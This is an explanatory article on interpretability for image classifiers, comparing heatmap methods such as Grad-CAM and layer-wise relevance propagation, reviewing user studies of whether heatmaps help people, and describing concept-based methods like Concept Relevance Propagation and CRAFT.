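# Explanations that say where a model looks and what it sees there

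## What does a heatmap tell a person, and what does it leave out?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as breeds of dog or stages of a disease. Most are neural networks, which engineers train on labelled images instead of writing recognition rules. Training adjusts millions of internal numbers until the network's answers mostly match the labels. The network may then be very accurate, but nobody can tell from those numbers why it gave a particular answer. Researchers in explainable AI try to supply the reason in a form that people can use. For images, this is usually a heatmap (also called a saliency map or attribution map), a picture that marks how much each part of an input affected the model's output. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) ranks heatmaps as the most common type of explanation that works by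 highlighting regions.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner used for each X-ray. Scanner type is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the right answer in the training data but isn't a sound reason for it. Such a network may fail in a hospital with different scanners, and an explanation should reveal the problem before anyone installs the network.

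### Inside an image classifier

A classifier takes in a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. It calculates a score for every category and converts the scores into probabilities. The calculation happens in layers, each working on the numbers from the layer before. In the networks used in most of this research, a layer runs the same set of feature detectors at every position of the image. Each detector is called a channel, and the number that an internal unit produces for a given input is called its activation.

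*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes the activations of one layer as a cube, with two dimensions for position in the image and a third for channels. In GoogLeNet, the paper's example classifier, early layers respond to edges, and later ones contain channels for things like floppy ears, dog snouts and fur. A concept is a pattern of this sort that people can recognise and that a channel, a group of channels or a direction (a fixed mixture of channels) represents. When GoogLeNet labels a photograph as a Labrador retriever, the cube therefore shows both which channels responded and at which positions.

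### How a heatmap comes about

A heatmap method takes a trained model, one image and the category whose score needs explaining. It returns a number for each pixel, or for each cell of a coarser grid, and a drawing program turns the numbers into colours over the image. Three methods recur throughout the research:

- Grad-CAM, the method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) presented in *Grad-CAM*, weights each channel of a late layer by how strongly the category's score responds to it, adds up the weighted channels at every position and keeps only the positive totals.
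- Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, moves in small steps from a neutral baseline, usually a black image, to the real image, and adds up each pixel's effect on the output along the way.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation, from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, shares the output score out backwards from layer to layer, keeping the total constant, until every pixel holds a portion.

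The resulting heatmaps look alike, but their numbers mean different things. With Integrated Gradients, they add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline. Layer-wise relevance propagation can give a pixel a negative value, which counts as evidence against the category, while Grad-CAM discards negative totals. The meanings vary even more with newer architectures such as vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) audited attempts to adapt Grad-CAM to these models and found that the maps do not necessarily explain the same thing. Some show the importance of patches and others show internal attention weights, and several of the audited papers did not fully specify which internal quantity they had used.

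All three methods use addition. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the Grad-CAM map is a 14 by 14 grid, and each of its 196 numbers is a weighted sum over all the channels at that position. Layer-wise relevance propagation gives each unit the sum of everything that reaches it from the layer above, whichever detectors it passed through. Suppose that at one spot a channel for red patches contributes 3 to the score and a channel for stripes contributes 1, while in another network the contributions are 1 and 3. Both heatmaps show a 4 there. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* points out that the sum can't be used to tell which detectors at a position contributed most.

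### Where, but not what

A heatmap shows where a model looked, but the viewer has to work out what the model saw there. *See What I Mean?* (2025) describes this process for a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish. The viewer notices the most prominent red region, infers from general knowledge of heatmaps that it mattered, and then uses what they know about the subject, the model and the method to decide what it means. This last step is a guess about the network, and it can be wrong without the viewer noticing.

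In one example, a classifier correctly identifies a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker, and its heatmap highlights the bird's head, most strongly the black eye and a red stripe. This shows the viewer where the evidence was, but not whether the network responded to the stripe's red color, its shape or both. It also does not show how much the eye and stripe mattered compared with the texture of the plumage. Heatmaps for other bird species do not answer these questions, because they nearly always highlight the head or upper body too.

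A network that estimates age put three people into the groups 3 to 7, 25 to 32, and 60 or over, and all three heatmaps marked the eyes. The heatmaps suggest that eyes matter for age, but they can't explain why the network gave three different answers. An analysis of the network's concepts could explain this. It pointed to large irises and round eyes for the child, more visible white of the eye and more apparent eyebrows for the younger adult, and heavy wrinkles and pronounced tear sacs for the oldest person.

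Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) use animal ears to make the same point in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Someone who learns that a network uses the ear still does not know whether the network responds to a pointed or round tip, or to a narrow or broad base. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) say in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* that this gap is a problem when what a person sees in the highlighted area differs from what the model detects there.

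A sharper heatmap shows some of what a coarse one leaves out. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that their coarse map locates a cat without making clear why the network chose "tiger cat". When they multiplied it by a finer pixel-level map, the stripes, pointed ears and eyes stood out. This method can pick out features that have their own outlines, but it can't separate properties that occupy the same pixels, such as a stripe's colour, shape and texture.

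The heatmap may also not be the main problem. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) gives two hypotheses for why heatmaps help people so little in complex cases. The first is that they don't show what the model sees in the places it looks. The second is that models do not reason as humans do, in which case a richer explanation would faithfully report features that people find hard to recognise. Both hypotheses could be true, but only the first is a fault in the form of the explanation.

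A where-and-what explanation gives both the location of a feature and its content, such as its colour, shape, texture or name. It can be compared with a heatmap by expressive power, meaning the number of different accounts of a model's reasoning that a reader can tell apart using a given form of explanation. For the Flicker, the network might have used the stripe's colour, its shape, or both equally. If all three accounts produce the same heatmap, a reader can't use it to tell them apart. Separate maps for colour and shape would let the reader distinguish all three. This is a working definition, not an established measure. Because the count depends on which accounts someone thought to list, it is useful for comparing two forms of explanation on a stated question, but not for scoring one in general.

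A more expressive explanation isn't necessarily a better one, because it may misrepresent the model or be too complex to read. Colin and colleagues mention the extreme case of handing over all the network's parameters, which would be a complete explanation that no one could understand. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* notes that even a single layer has hundreds of channels and tens of thousands of individual units, far too many to show to a user. Any usable explanation therefore has to leave something out, and a heatmap leaves out what the model sees at each location.

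### Explanations of one prediction and of the whole model

Some explanations show what a model sees but not where it looks in a given image. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes local from global interpretability. A local explanation gives the reasons for one decision, such as the rejection of a loan application, while a global explanation describes general patterns. A heatmap is local. A typical global explanation for an image network shows what a unit represents through reference examples, which are images or patches from a dataset that strongly activate the unit. If every example for a unit contains a small red spot, people will reasonably conclude that the unit detects red spots.

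That conclusion is about the channel, so it doesn't show whether, where or how much the red-spot channel affected the score for this photograph of the Flicker. The heatmap shows a location but doesn't identify a channel. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* compares studying single inputs to inspecting a forest one tree at a time, which won't produce a map of the forest. The global views it discusses also have drawbacks.

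Most where-and-what explanations are based on joining the two kinds. One way is to split the heatmap into concept maps, each showing only the evidence that passed through one concept, and to put reference examples beside each map. Such explanations can still vary in how precisely they describe what the model sees. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors that seem to differ in how droopy or long the ears are and in what surrounds them, so the label "floppy ear" leaves out detail that example images would show.

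### Four ways to measure whether an explanation helps

Whether any of this benefits people is a matter for experiments, and experimenters have measured four different things.

Forward simulation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim define it, tests understanding by giving a person an explanation and an input and asking them to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Colin and colleagues made the test stricter by hiding the explanations during the test. Their participants studied five images with the model's predictions and explanations, then predicted its answers for seven new images without explanations, and did this three times. If the explanations had been visible during the test, people could have scored perfectly by reading the answer from a picture that merely encoded it, without learning anything about the model. The utility score is the accuracy of people who saw explanations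 while studying divided by the accuracy of people who saw none. If the two groups reach 75% and 60%, the score is 1.25, and a score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference.

Other studies test whether people can detect a spurious feature. The experimenter has to know which networks rely on one, so Adebayo and colleagues planted the fault themselves. In one of their datasets, a hospital tag appeared on the hand X-rays of every child in the pre-puberty group. To confirm that a network relied on a planted feature, they added the feature to images the network had placed in other categories. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the category associated with the feature, and as sound if fewer than 10% switched for every feature tested. The test needs both kinds of network, because a participant who distrusted everything would catch all the faulty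 ones. In the accompanying study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Only some had been warned about possible spurious features, which matters because confirming a suspicion is easier than finding a fault nobody has mentioned.

The measure closest to practical use is how accurately people do their own task, such as the share of diagnoses that doctors get right when working with the model. A study using this measure needs two comparison groups, people with no AI and people who see the AI's answer without an explanation, because the answer alone may account for the whole gain in accuracy.

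Ratings are the easiest measure to collect. Participants score how much they trust the system or how clear they find the explanation.

Results on these measures can contradict one another. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers with either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 participants predicted the AI's answers. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, but trusted the AI that showed similar meals slightly more (3.55 against 3.40 on a five-point scale).

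In another experiment, participants judged the fat content themselves while seeing the AI's recommendation. This time they trusted the ingredient lists more, rating them 3.68 against 3.44 for the similar meals. But when the AI was wrong, they found the right answer only 48% of the time with ingredient lists, compared with 63% with similar meals. Only 65 people saw explanations in this experiment, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. The AI was simulated, so the findings concern how people use explanations, not whether explanations are true of a model.

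The discrepancy comes partly from how much attention people pay to the explanation. They have to study an AI's behaviour to predict its answer, but when making a decision they can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that participants did this more often with the ingredient lists, which took more effort to evaluate. The measures also require different information. A heatmap may be enough to reveal that a model relies on a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray, because the location nearly identifies what the model is using, but it may be useless for predicting how a network will distinguish two similar foxes. Even a person who can predict a model's answers perfectly will decide badly if they cannot tell when those answers are wrong.

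How people are observed can also change the result. When Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people make the same decisions while thinking aloud, 8 of them preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction experiment. Having to talk about the explanations probably made people pay attention to them.

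## How much do heatmaps help people?

Heatmaps help people with some tasks but make no measurable difference to many others. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies from 52 publications, the earliest from 2016. Every study used heatmaps from a real neural network and measured how well people performed a task. Müller left out studies that only asked people how much they liked or trusted the heatmaps.

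Of the 68 studies, 47 compared heatmaps with no explanation. Among these, 55.3% found a benefit, 70.2% found no effect and 29.8% found that heatmaps made people perform worse. The figures add up to more than 100% because a study could find a benefit in one condition and none in another. They don't measure the size of the effects. Müller also did not exclude studies with weak methods, and only about half of the 68 reported any statistical analysis. The review is therefore a better guide to which tasks heatmaps help with than to how much they help.

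Some of the harm came from overreliance. When a heatmap highlights a sensible-looking area, people tend to assume the model is right and agree with it more often, even when it is wrong. In one study, heatmaps led doctors to diagnose disease in normal images. People can also miss important features that a heatmap doesn't highlight. In several studies, heatmaps also slowed people down.

### When a location is enough

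The task made a large difference. Müller separates tasks about the AI, such as predicting a model's answer or noticing that it relies on a spurious feature, from tasks about the image, such as naming a bird or diagnosing a scan with the model's help. Most of the benefits appeared in tasks about the AI, and the evidence was most consistent for spotting spurious features.

For tasks about the image, the results were much poorer. Heatmaps did not help people estimate ages from faces or help experts recognise mines in sonar images, and they usually did not help doctors classify medical images. A few studies reported that heatmaps helped people recognise objects, but these studies used weak comparisons, such as random guessing. The exception was teaching, where heatmaps that pointed out the relevant features made novices more accurate in a later test of telling similar categories apart.

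According to Müller, heatmaps help when the task requires the kind of information they can convey. This depends on whether a location tells people what they need to know to do the task. If a network recognises wolves by the snow behind them, a heatmap that highlights the background tells people nearly everything they need to know. With two similar species of fox, the heatmap may mark the same part of the head for both without showing how they differ. In the age task, people probably already knew to look at the wrinkles, but not how to estimate an age from them.

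This idea would explain why studies with the same instructions, such as "predict the model's answer", get different results. But Müller had to infer from the published descriptions what each task required, and acknowledges that this is prone to error. The idea fits the collected results well, but correctly predicting new results would be stronger evidence.

How much heatmaps help also depends on whether the model is right. In tasks about the AI, they helped mostly when the model was wrong, because an odd highlight can alert people to a mistake. In tasks about the image, they helped only when the model was right, because they directed people to useful evidence only in those cases.

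### The same test with three kinds of problem

The benchmark by Colin and colleagues comes close to a direct test of Müller's idea. The participants' task was always to predict a network's answers, but what they had to work out differed between three scenarios:

- **Husky or wolf.** The network classified the animals by their background, such as snow or grass, and participants had to discover this. The network was wrong on half of the images, so a participant who simply named the animal would be right only half the time.
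- **Leaves.** The network distinguished two plant families, Betulaceae and Celastraceae. Colin and colleagues chose families that people could not separate by leaf shape, so participants had to learn from details such as the veins or the leaf's edge.
- **Foxes.** The network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to work out when it would do so. Again, half of its answers were wrong. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images.

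Of the 1,150 people who took part online, about 240 in each scenario passed the screening. Colin and colleagues divided each scenario's participants into eight groups of about 30. Six groups saw heatmaps, each from a different method, and one group saw no explanation. The last group, a control, saw maps of the most eye-catching parts of each image, calculated without the network. This group would also improve if seeing any picture beside the photograph made people concentrate harder.

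Everyone went through three rounds of studying examples and then predicting answers without explanations. Colin and colleagues calculated a utility ratio for each round and combined the three into one score. In the husky scenario, people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the answers correctly in the three rounds. People who had studied the examples without explanations predicted 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% correctly. The ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, and the overall score is 1.34.

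| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control (ignores the network) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Occlusion covers parts of the image and records how the output changes. Saliency, SmoothGrad and Gradient × Input are all based on how sensitive the output is to each pixel. SmoothGrad averages this sensitivity over several noisy copies of the image.

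Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no explanation for huskies and wolves. Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better than no explanation for leaves, though the gains were smaller. No method helped for foxes. The control did not help in any scenario, so the gains in the first two did not come from extra attention alone. The best method also changed with the problem. Saliency shared the top score for leaves and the bottom one for huskies and wolves.

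Colin and colleagues then tested whether heatmaps failed on foxes because they were less faithful there, meaning that they matched the network's computation less well. They measured faithfulness by removing the pixels that each heatmap ranked highest and recording how far the network's score fell. Faithfulness did not explain the failure, and in the other two scenarios some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful. The fox heatmaps were also not noticeably more complex, judging by how well they compressed as image files.

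A third measure, how similar the highlighted regions of the two categories looked, did fit the results. The more similar the regions looked, the less the heatmaps helped, and for foxes they looked very similar with every method. This supports the view that people needed to know what the network saw in those regions. But the evidence is only a correlation across three scenarios, which also differed in subject, network and difficulty. Later experiments with concept-based explanations ran a stronger test by supplying the missing information and checking whether people's predictions improved.

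### Noticing a feature without predicting the model

Similar-looking foxes are a hard case, but an earlier experiment found that heatmaps helped only a little with cats and horses. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could consult 12 similar ones together with the network's answers. Six were correct detections, three were missed animals and three were false alarms. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps for these examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation.

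People with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the network's answers correctly, compared with 55.1% for people without them. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Both groups scored below the 71% they would have got by answering "yes" every time, since the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs.

The heatmaps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. The researchers asked participants which features they thought the network used, and sorted the answers into features that a heatmap can mark, such as ears, legs or fur, and general properties, such as colour, contrast or background. Markable features made up 83.9% of the answers from people with heatmaps and 54.6% from people without them. But a person who knows that the legs mattered in one photograph still can't tell how much they will matter in the next, where the horse may be standing at a different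 angle. The heatmaps may also have drawn attention away from properties like lighting, which affect the whole image.

Participants in all groups overestimated the network. They expected it to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in 42.9%. They predicted 79.4% of its correct detections, but fewer than half of its false alarms and misses. Heatmaps are of little use for a missed animal, because they usually highlight very little when the network has found little evidence, and they can't show that something was absent.

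### Misreading the location itself

People can also go wrong when they only need to know where a model looks. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) built a test using photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption written on them. They trained several networks on these images and varied how often the caption was wrong. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. To find out which, they tested each network on photographs without captions. A network that was still accurate must have been using the picture.

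Fifty people then looked at heatmaps from one of two networks. One network had been trained with captions that were always right, and the other with captions that were always random words. The heatmaps came from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each of six tasks, participants saw four photographs with heatmaps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

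The caption and the pictured object are in different places, so a good heatmap should have been able to settle this question. Also, whenever one of the two methods led people to the right answer, the other did not. At least some of the fault must therefore lie with the heatmaps, although the experiment can't show how much people added by misreading them. The result also limits Müller's account, because a heatmap may be the right kind of explanation for a task and still fail if the method produces a misleading map or people misread it.

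How a heatmap is drawn can also affect how people read it. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked people whether heatmaps lined up with an object in the image. The answers depended on whether the same kind of data appeared as continuous colours, contour lines or a solid shape. People were also more willing to accept a map that spilled over the edges of the object than one that covered too little of it. Changing the colour scale or the cut-off can therefore change what viewers conclude about a model, even when the model and the explanation method stay the same.

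### Checking the model's answers

People often have to decide whether to accept a model's answer. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), gave this task to 320 members of the public, who saw a photograph with the network's label and confidence and judged whether the label was correct. Some saw nothing else, while others also saw either a heatmap or the three most similar training images from the category the network chose. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best supports the answer. Another group saw heatmaps of the most prominent object, which a separate program produced without using the classifier.

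Half of the participants judged a wide range of ImageNet photographs and half judged dog breeds. A third of the test images were adversarial, meaning the researchers had made tiny changes to the pixels to cause the network to fail.

On the general photographs, people who saw only the network's confidence were right 72.4% of the time. Grad-CAM made almost no difference (72.6%), and Extremal Perturbation raised accuracy slightly, to 73.9%. People who saw similar training images did best, at 76.1%, significantly better than people who saw Grad-CAM. The training images showed what the network's chosen category looked like, so people could notice when the photograph did not match. Heatmaps often marked the main object whether the label was right or wrong.

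None of the explanations helped people on dog images. People who saw only the confidence were right 61.7% of the time. Accuracy fell significantly with Extremal Perturbation, to 56.7%, and with similar training images, to 57.2%. With Grad-CAM it was 60.6%, which was not significantly different from showing the confidence alone. The heatmaps tended to cover a broad area of the dog's body without picking out a distinguishing feature, and the training images often showed a breed that most people could not tell from the right one. When the network was wrong about an adversarial image, both kinds of explanation tended to make people agree with it.

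The results look better for heatmaps if one leaves out the adversarial images and weights the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. On general photographs, a simple rule that accepted every label above a certain confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence reached 84.8%, and people who also saw heatmaps reached up to 88.8%. But the heatmaps that did not depend on the classifier also helped, so people did not need information about the network for this kind of gain. On dog images, people with heatmaps or confidence alone averaged about 76%, below the rule's 81.1%. Only people who saw similar training images did better than the rule, at 82.9%.

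Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine-learning researchers on the general photographs. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time and the six who used training images 76.7%. The groups are too small for a firm conclusion, but there is no sign that heatmaps helped these experts more than training images did.

### Would a better heatmap help?

The heatmaps in these experiments may not have been good enough. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested this possibility in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* with an artificial "oracle" heatmap. They drew it by simple rules to point people to the right answer, rather than calculating it from a network's internal workings.

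Im and colleagues tested 43 people with experience of machine learning and later excluded one. In one task, participants compared two networks that were supposed to detect trains and buses. One had been trained correctly, and the other on mislabelled photographs of cars, vans and trucks. For each of 12 images, participants chose the network they thought was more likely to be right. In the other task, they predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a network's answer. Each person saw either no explanation or one of three kinds of heatmap: SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or the oracle. Some people saw heatmaps only while studying examples, and others also saw them during the test.

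None of the heatmaps produced a significant improvement. Even with the oracle available during the test, people chose the better network 75.6% of the time, compared with 67.8% for people without explanations. In the blurring task, the figures were 68.1% and 56.9%. Each group had only about six people, and the margins of error were around ten percentage points, so the oracle may have helped without the study being able to detect it. But people did not make full use of the oracle. In the first task, the difference between the two networks' oracle heatmaps always indicated the right choice, so anyone who had worked out the rule could have answered every question correctly.

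As in the experiment with cats and horses, some people learned something about the networks without making significantly better predictions. When Im and colleagues asked people to describe the two networks, 41.7% of those who had seen the oracle mentioned false alarms on cars, compared with 16.7% of those who had seen no explanation. In the blurring task, heatmaps may have distracted people from a simple pattern. If the network had found no train or bus in the original image, blurring did not change its answer. Of the people without explanations, 83.3% described this pattern, compared with only 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM.

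Müller's review also suggests that better heatmaps would not be enough. In several studies, people did about as well with deliberately distorted or misplaced heatmaps as with normal ones, as one would expect if the tasks did not depend on location. When location does matter, as in searching an image for a target, badly placed highlights can hurt people's performance.

### Experiments since the review

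Müller finished searching the literature in February 2024. Newer experiments mostly compare one kind of heatmap with another, so they do not show whether people would do just as well without heatmaps.

The most thorough of these studies, *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025), tested 166 graduates in information and communication technology. Participants saw heatmaps for 12 categories of image, estimated how accurate the network was on each category and predicted which of six further images it would classify correctly. Each person saw heatmaps from only one method: Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation (which mostly marks edges) or LIME (which marks whole segments of the image).

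People's estimates of the network's accuracy were off by an average of 18.1 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20.3 with Guided Backpropagation and 21.3 with LIME. Grad-CAM's advantage over each of the other two was significant. Even with Grad-CAM, people made the wrong prediction for 37% of the individual images. They trusted all three methods about equally and were equally satisfied with them, so their ratings would not have shown which one worked best. Automatic quality scores would have been misleading, since Guided Backpropagation came first on four of the seven that Kares and colleagues calculated. Colin and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues had also found that such scores are a poor measure of how useful a heatmap is to people.

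Three studies from 2026 used narrower measures. In *MorphoSHAP*, 43 people tried to name an object from a heatmap and a version of the photograph with parts hidden. In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, 200 people looked at heatmaps of photographs that contained at least two objects and said which one the model was focusing on. Both tasks test whether a heatmap marks a recognisable object, but a person can pass them without learning how the model tells that object from a similar one. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, 65 graduate students rated whether heatmaps gave enough information and made them trust the model. Ratings of this kind did not distinguish the three methods in the experiment by Kares and colleagues.

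*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) points out that heatmaps can answer different questions. One heatmap may show why a network called a photograph a sports car, while another shows why it chose that category over a similar one. Viewers who don't know which question a heatmap answers may misinterpret it. Even when they do know, a heatmap of the second kind gives only a location. Müller suggests adding what the model sees there, and found that people did better with such combinations in every study that had tried them, although researchers often design these comparisons to show off a new method.

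## How can one heatmap be split into a map for each concept?

A heatmap method discards information about what the model saw when it adds together the evidence from different detectors. Concept Relevance Propagation intervenes before this addition to produce a separate map for each concept, as Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues describe in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022). It extends layer-wise relevance propagation, a heatmap method that distributes a category's score backwards through the network. Other methods first search the network's activations for recurring patterns, then locate each pattern in the image.

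### Sharing out the score

Take one unit, j, and the units in the layer below that feed into it. Each lower unit i contributes its activation multiplied by a learned weight. Call this contribution zᵢⱼ, and call the sum of all the contributions to the unit zⱼ. By the time the backward pass reaches unit j, the unit already holds some relevance, Rⱼ, which is its portion of the category's score. The method passes this relevance down in proportion to the contributions:

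R(i ← j) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

If two lower units contributed 2 and 1 to unit j, and j holds a relevance of 6, they receive 4 and 2. A lower unit usually feeds many units above it, and its relevance is the sum of what they all send back. Because the fractions zᵢⱼ / zⱼ add up to one for each unit j, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. This property, called conservation, means that the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the model's output score.

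Contributions can also be negative. If two lower units contributed 3 and −1, the total is 2, and a relevance of 6 splits into 9 and −3. The sum is still 6, but the individual values can become very large when positive and negative contributions almost cancel. Practical versions of the method therefore modify the rule, often by adding a small constant to the denominator. This makes the map more stable, but relevance is then only approximately conserved.

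### Letting one concept through

An ordinary heatmap already involves some filtering at the top of the network. To explain the category "dog", the method starts from the score for "dog" and sets all the other scores to zero. Concept Relevance Propagation applies the same filter inside the network:

1. Run the image through the network and store every activation.
2. Start from the score of one category and share it out backwards as far as a chosen layer.
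3. At that layer, keep the relevance in the chosen channel, at every position, and set the relevance in all other channels to zero.
4. Share out what remains down to the pixels. The result is the concept map.
5. Add up the map to get the concept's relevance, and divide by the total for the category to get its share.

In the formula, this filter is a mask mⱼ that equals 1 for units in the chosen channel and 0 for the rest:

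R(i ← j) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × mⱼ × Rⱼ

The mask leaves the fractions unchanged, so the maps for all the channels of one layer add up to the ordinary heatmap. Users can also combine conditions. Choosing two channels in the same layer lets through relevance that passed through either of them, while choosing one channel in each of two layers lets through only relevance that passed through both. Adding maps from different layers would count the same relevance more than once, because it passes through every layer.

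The sums can correct a false impression from the colours. In one photograph of a dog, the ordinary heatmap is brightest at the eye, but Achtibat and colleagues found that the "fur" concept contributed more to the score than the "eye" concept. The fur's relevance was spread thinly over much of the image, while the eye's was concentrated in a few pixels.

The method can also add up each concept's relevance within one region of the image to show which concepts matter most there. For the Northern Flicker, the woodpecker whose heatmap highlighted its head, two channels for dotted texture were the most relevant on the upper body, and channels for "red spot" and "black eyes" were the most relevant on the head. The dots contributed most to the prediction overall, and the network also used a streak of red in the tail feathers.

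You can also trace relevance from one concept down to the simpler concepts it depends on. In a photograph of a colourful bird called a bee-eater, a channel that seemed to stand for "animal on branch" drew its relevance from lower channels for wood, horizontal structures and colourful feathers.

### Two models with the same heatmap

A made-up example shows what the split adds. Two models give a four-pixel image the same score and the same heatmap. In the layer of interest, each model has one channel for "red" and one for "stripes".

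| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap of both models | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Model A, "red" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Model A, "stripes" | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Model B, "red" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Model B, "stripes" | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Stripes account for 60% of the score in model A, while red accounts for 90% in model B. The difference is clearest at pixel 1, the most important pixel in both heatmaps, where model A mainly used the stripes and model B used only the colour. Someone who saw only the heatmaps would have no reason to expect the two models to behave differently on a grey striped object.

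A pixel can be blank in the heatmap because the contributions of different concepts cancel out. If red contributed 0.2 at pixel 4 and stripes contributed −0.2, the heatmap would still show 0, but the concept maps would show both contributions. Negative values also make percentages harder to read. If one concept has a relevance of 1.4 in a total of 1.0, its share is 140%, and the other concepts together have −40%. In such cases the raw sums are clearer than the shares.

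### Choosing the reference examples

The masks select channels by index, so a person still needs reference examples to tell that a channel stands for "red". Activation maximisation, the usual way to choose these examples, ranks images by the channel's total activation or its highest activation at any one position.

Relevance Maximization, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced alongside the concept maps, ranks images by the channel's relevance to a prediction instead of its activation. The two rankings differ because relevance also depends on how later layers use the activation. Suppose a channel has an activation of 10 on one image, but the later layers hardly use it, so its relevance is only 1. On another image, the channel's activation is 4, but the later layers use it heavily, so its relevance is 8. Activation maximisation ranks the first image higher, while Relevance Maximization ranks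 the second higher.

One network was using a watermark on a photograph of a safe. The images that most activated the channels involved suggested that these channels detected white strokes, but the images chosen by relevance showed written characters, which describes the network's use of the channels more specifically. One of these channels also helped the network recognise pumas by their whiskers and spiderwebs by their threads. Relevance Maximization can show these uses separately because it can choose different examples for each category.

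Relevance can also separate channels that look interchangeable. Four channels in a later layer of the same network responded to buttons and keys. When the image showed a remote control, the two channels for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control" and a channel for keyboard layouts counted against it. For a laptop, the pattern was almost the opposite. The fourth channel hardly mattered for either category but was highly relevant for typewriter keyboards.

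The drawback is that examples chosen by relevance show a channel only where it was useful for a prediction. If something unrelated also activates the channel, these examples may not reveal it. When a channel's meaning is in doubt, it makes sense to look at the examples ranked by activation as well as those ranked by relevance.

Concept Relevance Propagation needs no labelled concepts and no retraining. A concept map takes about as long as one backward pass, and a full overview of the concepts in an image takes seconds. The main assumption is that a channel corresponds to something people can recognise. Achtibat and colleagues treat each channel as one concept for simplicity, but acknowledge that several channels may encode a concept together. The method can mask a group of channels just as easily, but someone first has to decide which channels belong together.

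### Finding concepts that span several channels

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) uses an algorithm to find the groups by looking for mixtures of channels that keep occurring together. To explain a category such as "chain saw", CRAFT collects images that the network assigns to that category, rightly or wrongly, because the aim is to understand the network rather than the labels. It then cuts many smaller crops from these images and enlarges each to full size.

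The crops are meant to avoid a problem with an earlier method, ACE, which cuts out irregular segments and fills the area around them with a plain colour. That fill can itself affect the network's response. Modern networks are often trained on cropped images, so a crop is a less unusual input.

The network processes every crop up to a chosen layer, and CRAFT averages each channel's activation over all positions. This gives a table, A, with a row for each crop and a column for each channel. CRAFT then looks for two smaller tables that approximately reproduce it when multiplied:

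A ≈ UWᵀ

Each concept is a column of W, which lists how much of each channel the concept contains. Each row of U lists how much of each concept a crop contains. CRAFT searches for the U and W that minimize the squared difference between A and UWᵀ, without allowing negative numbers in either table. Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts in all their experiments.

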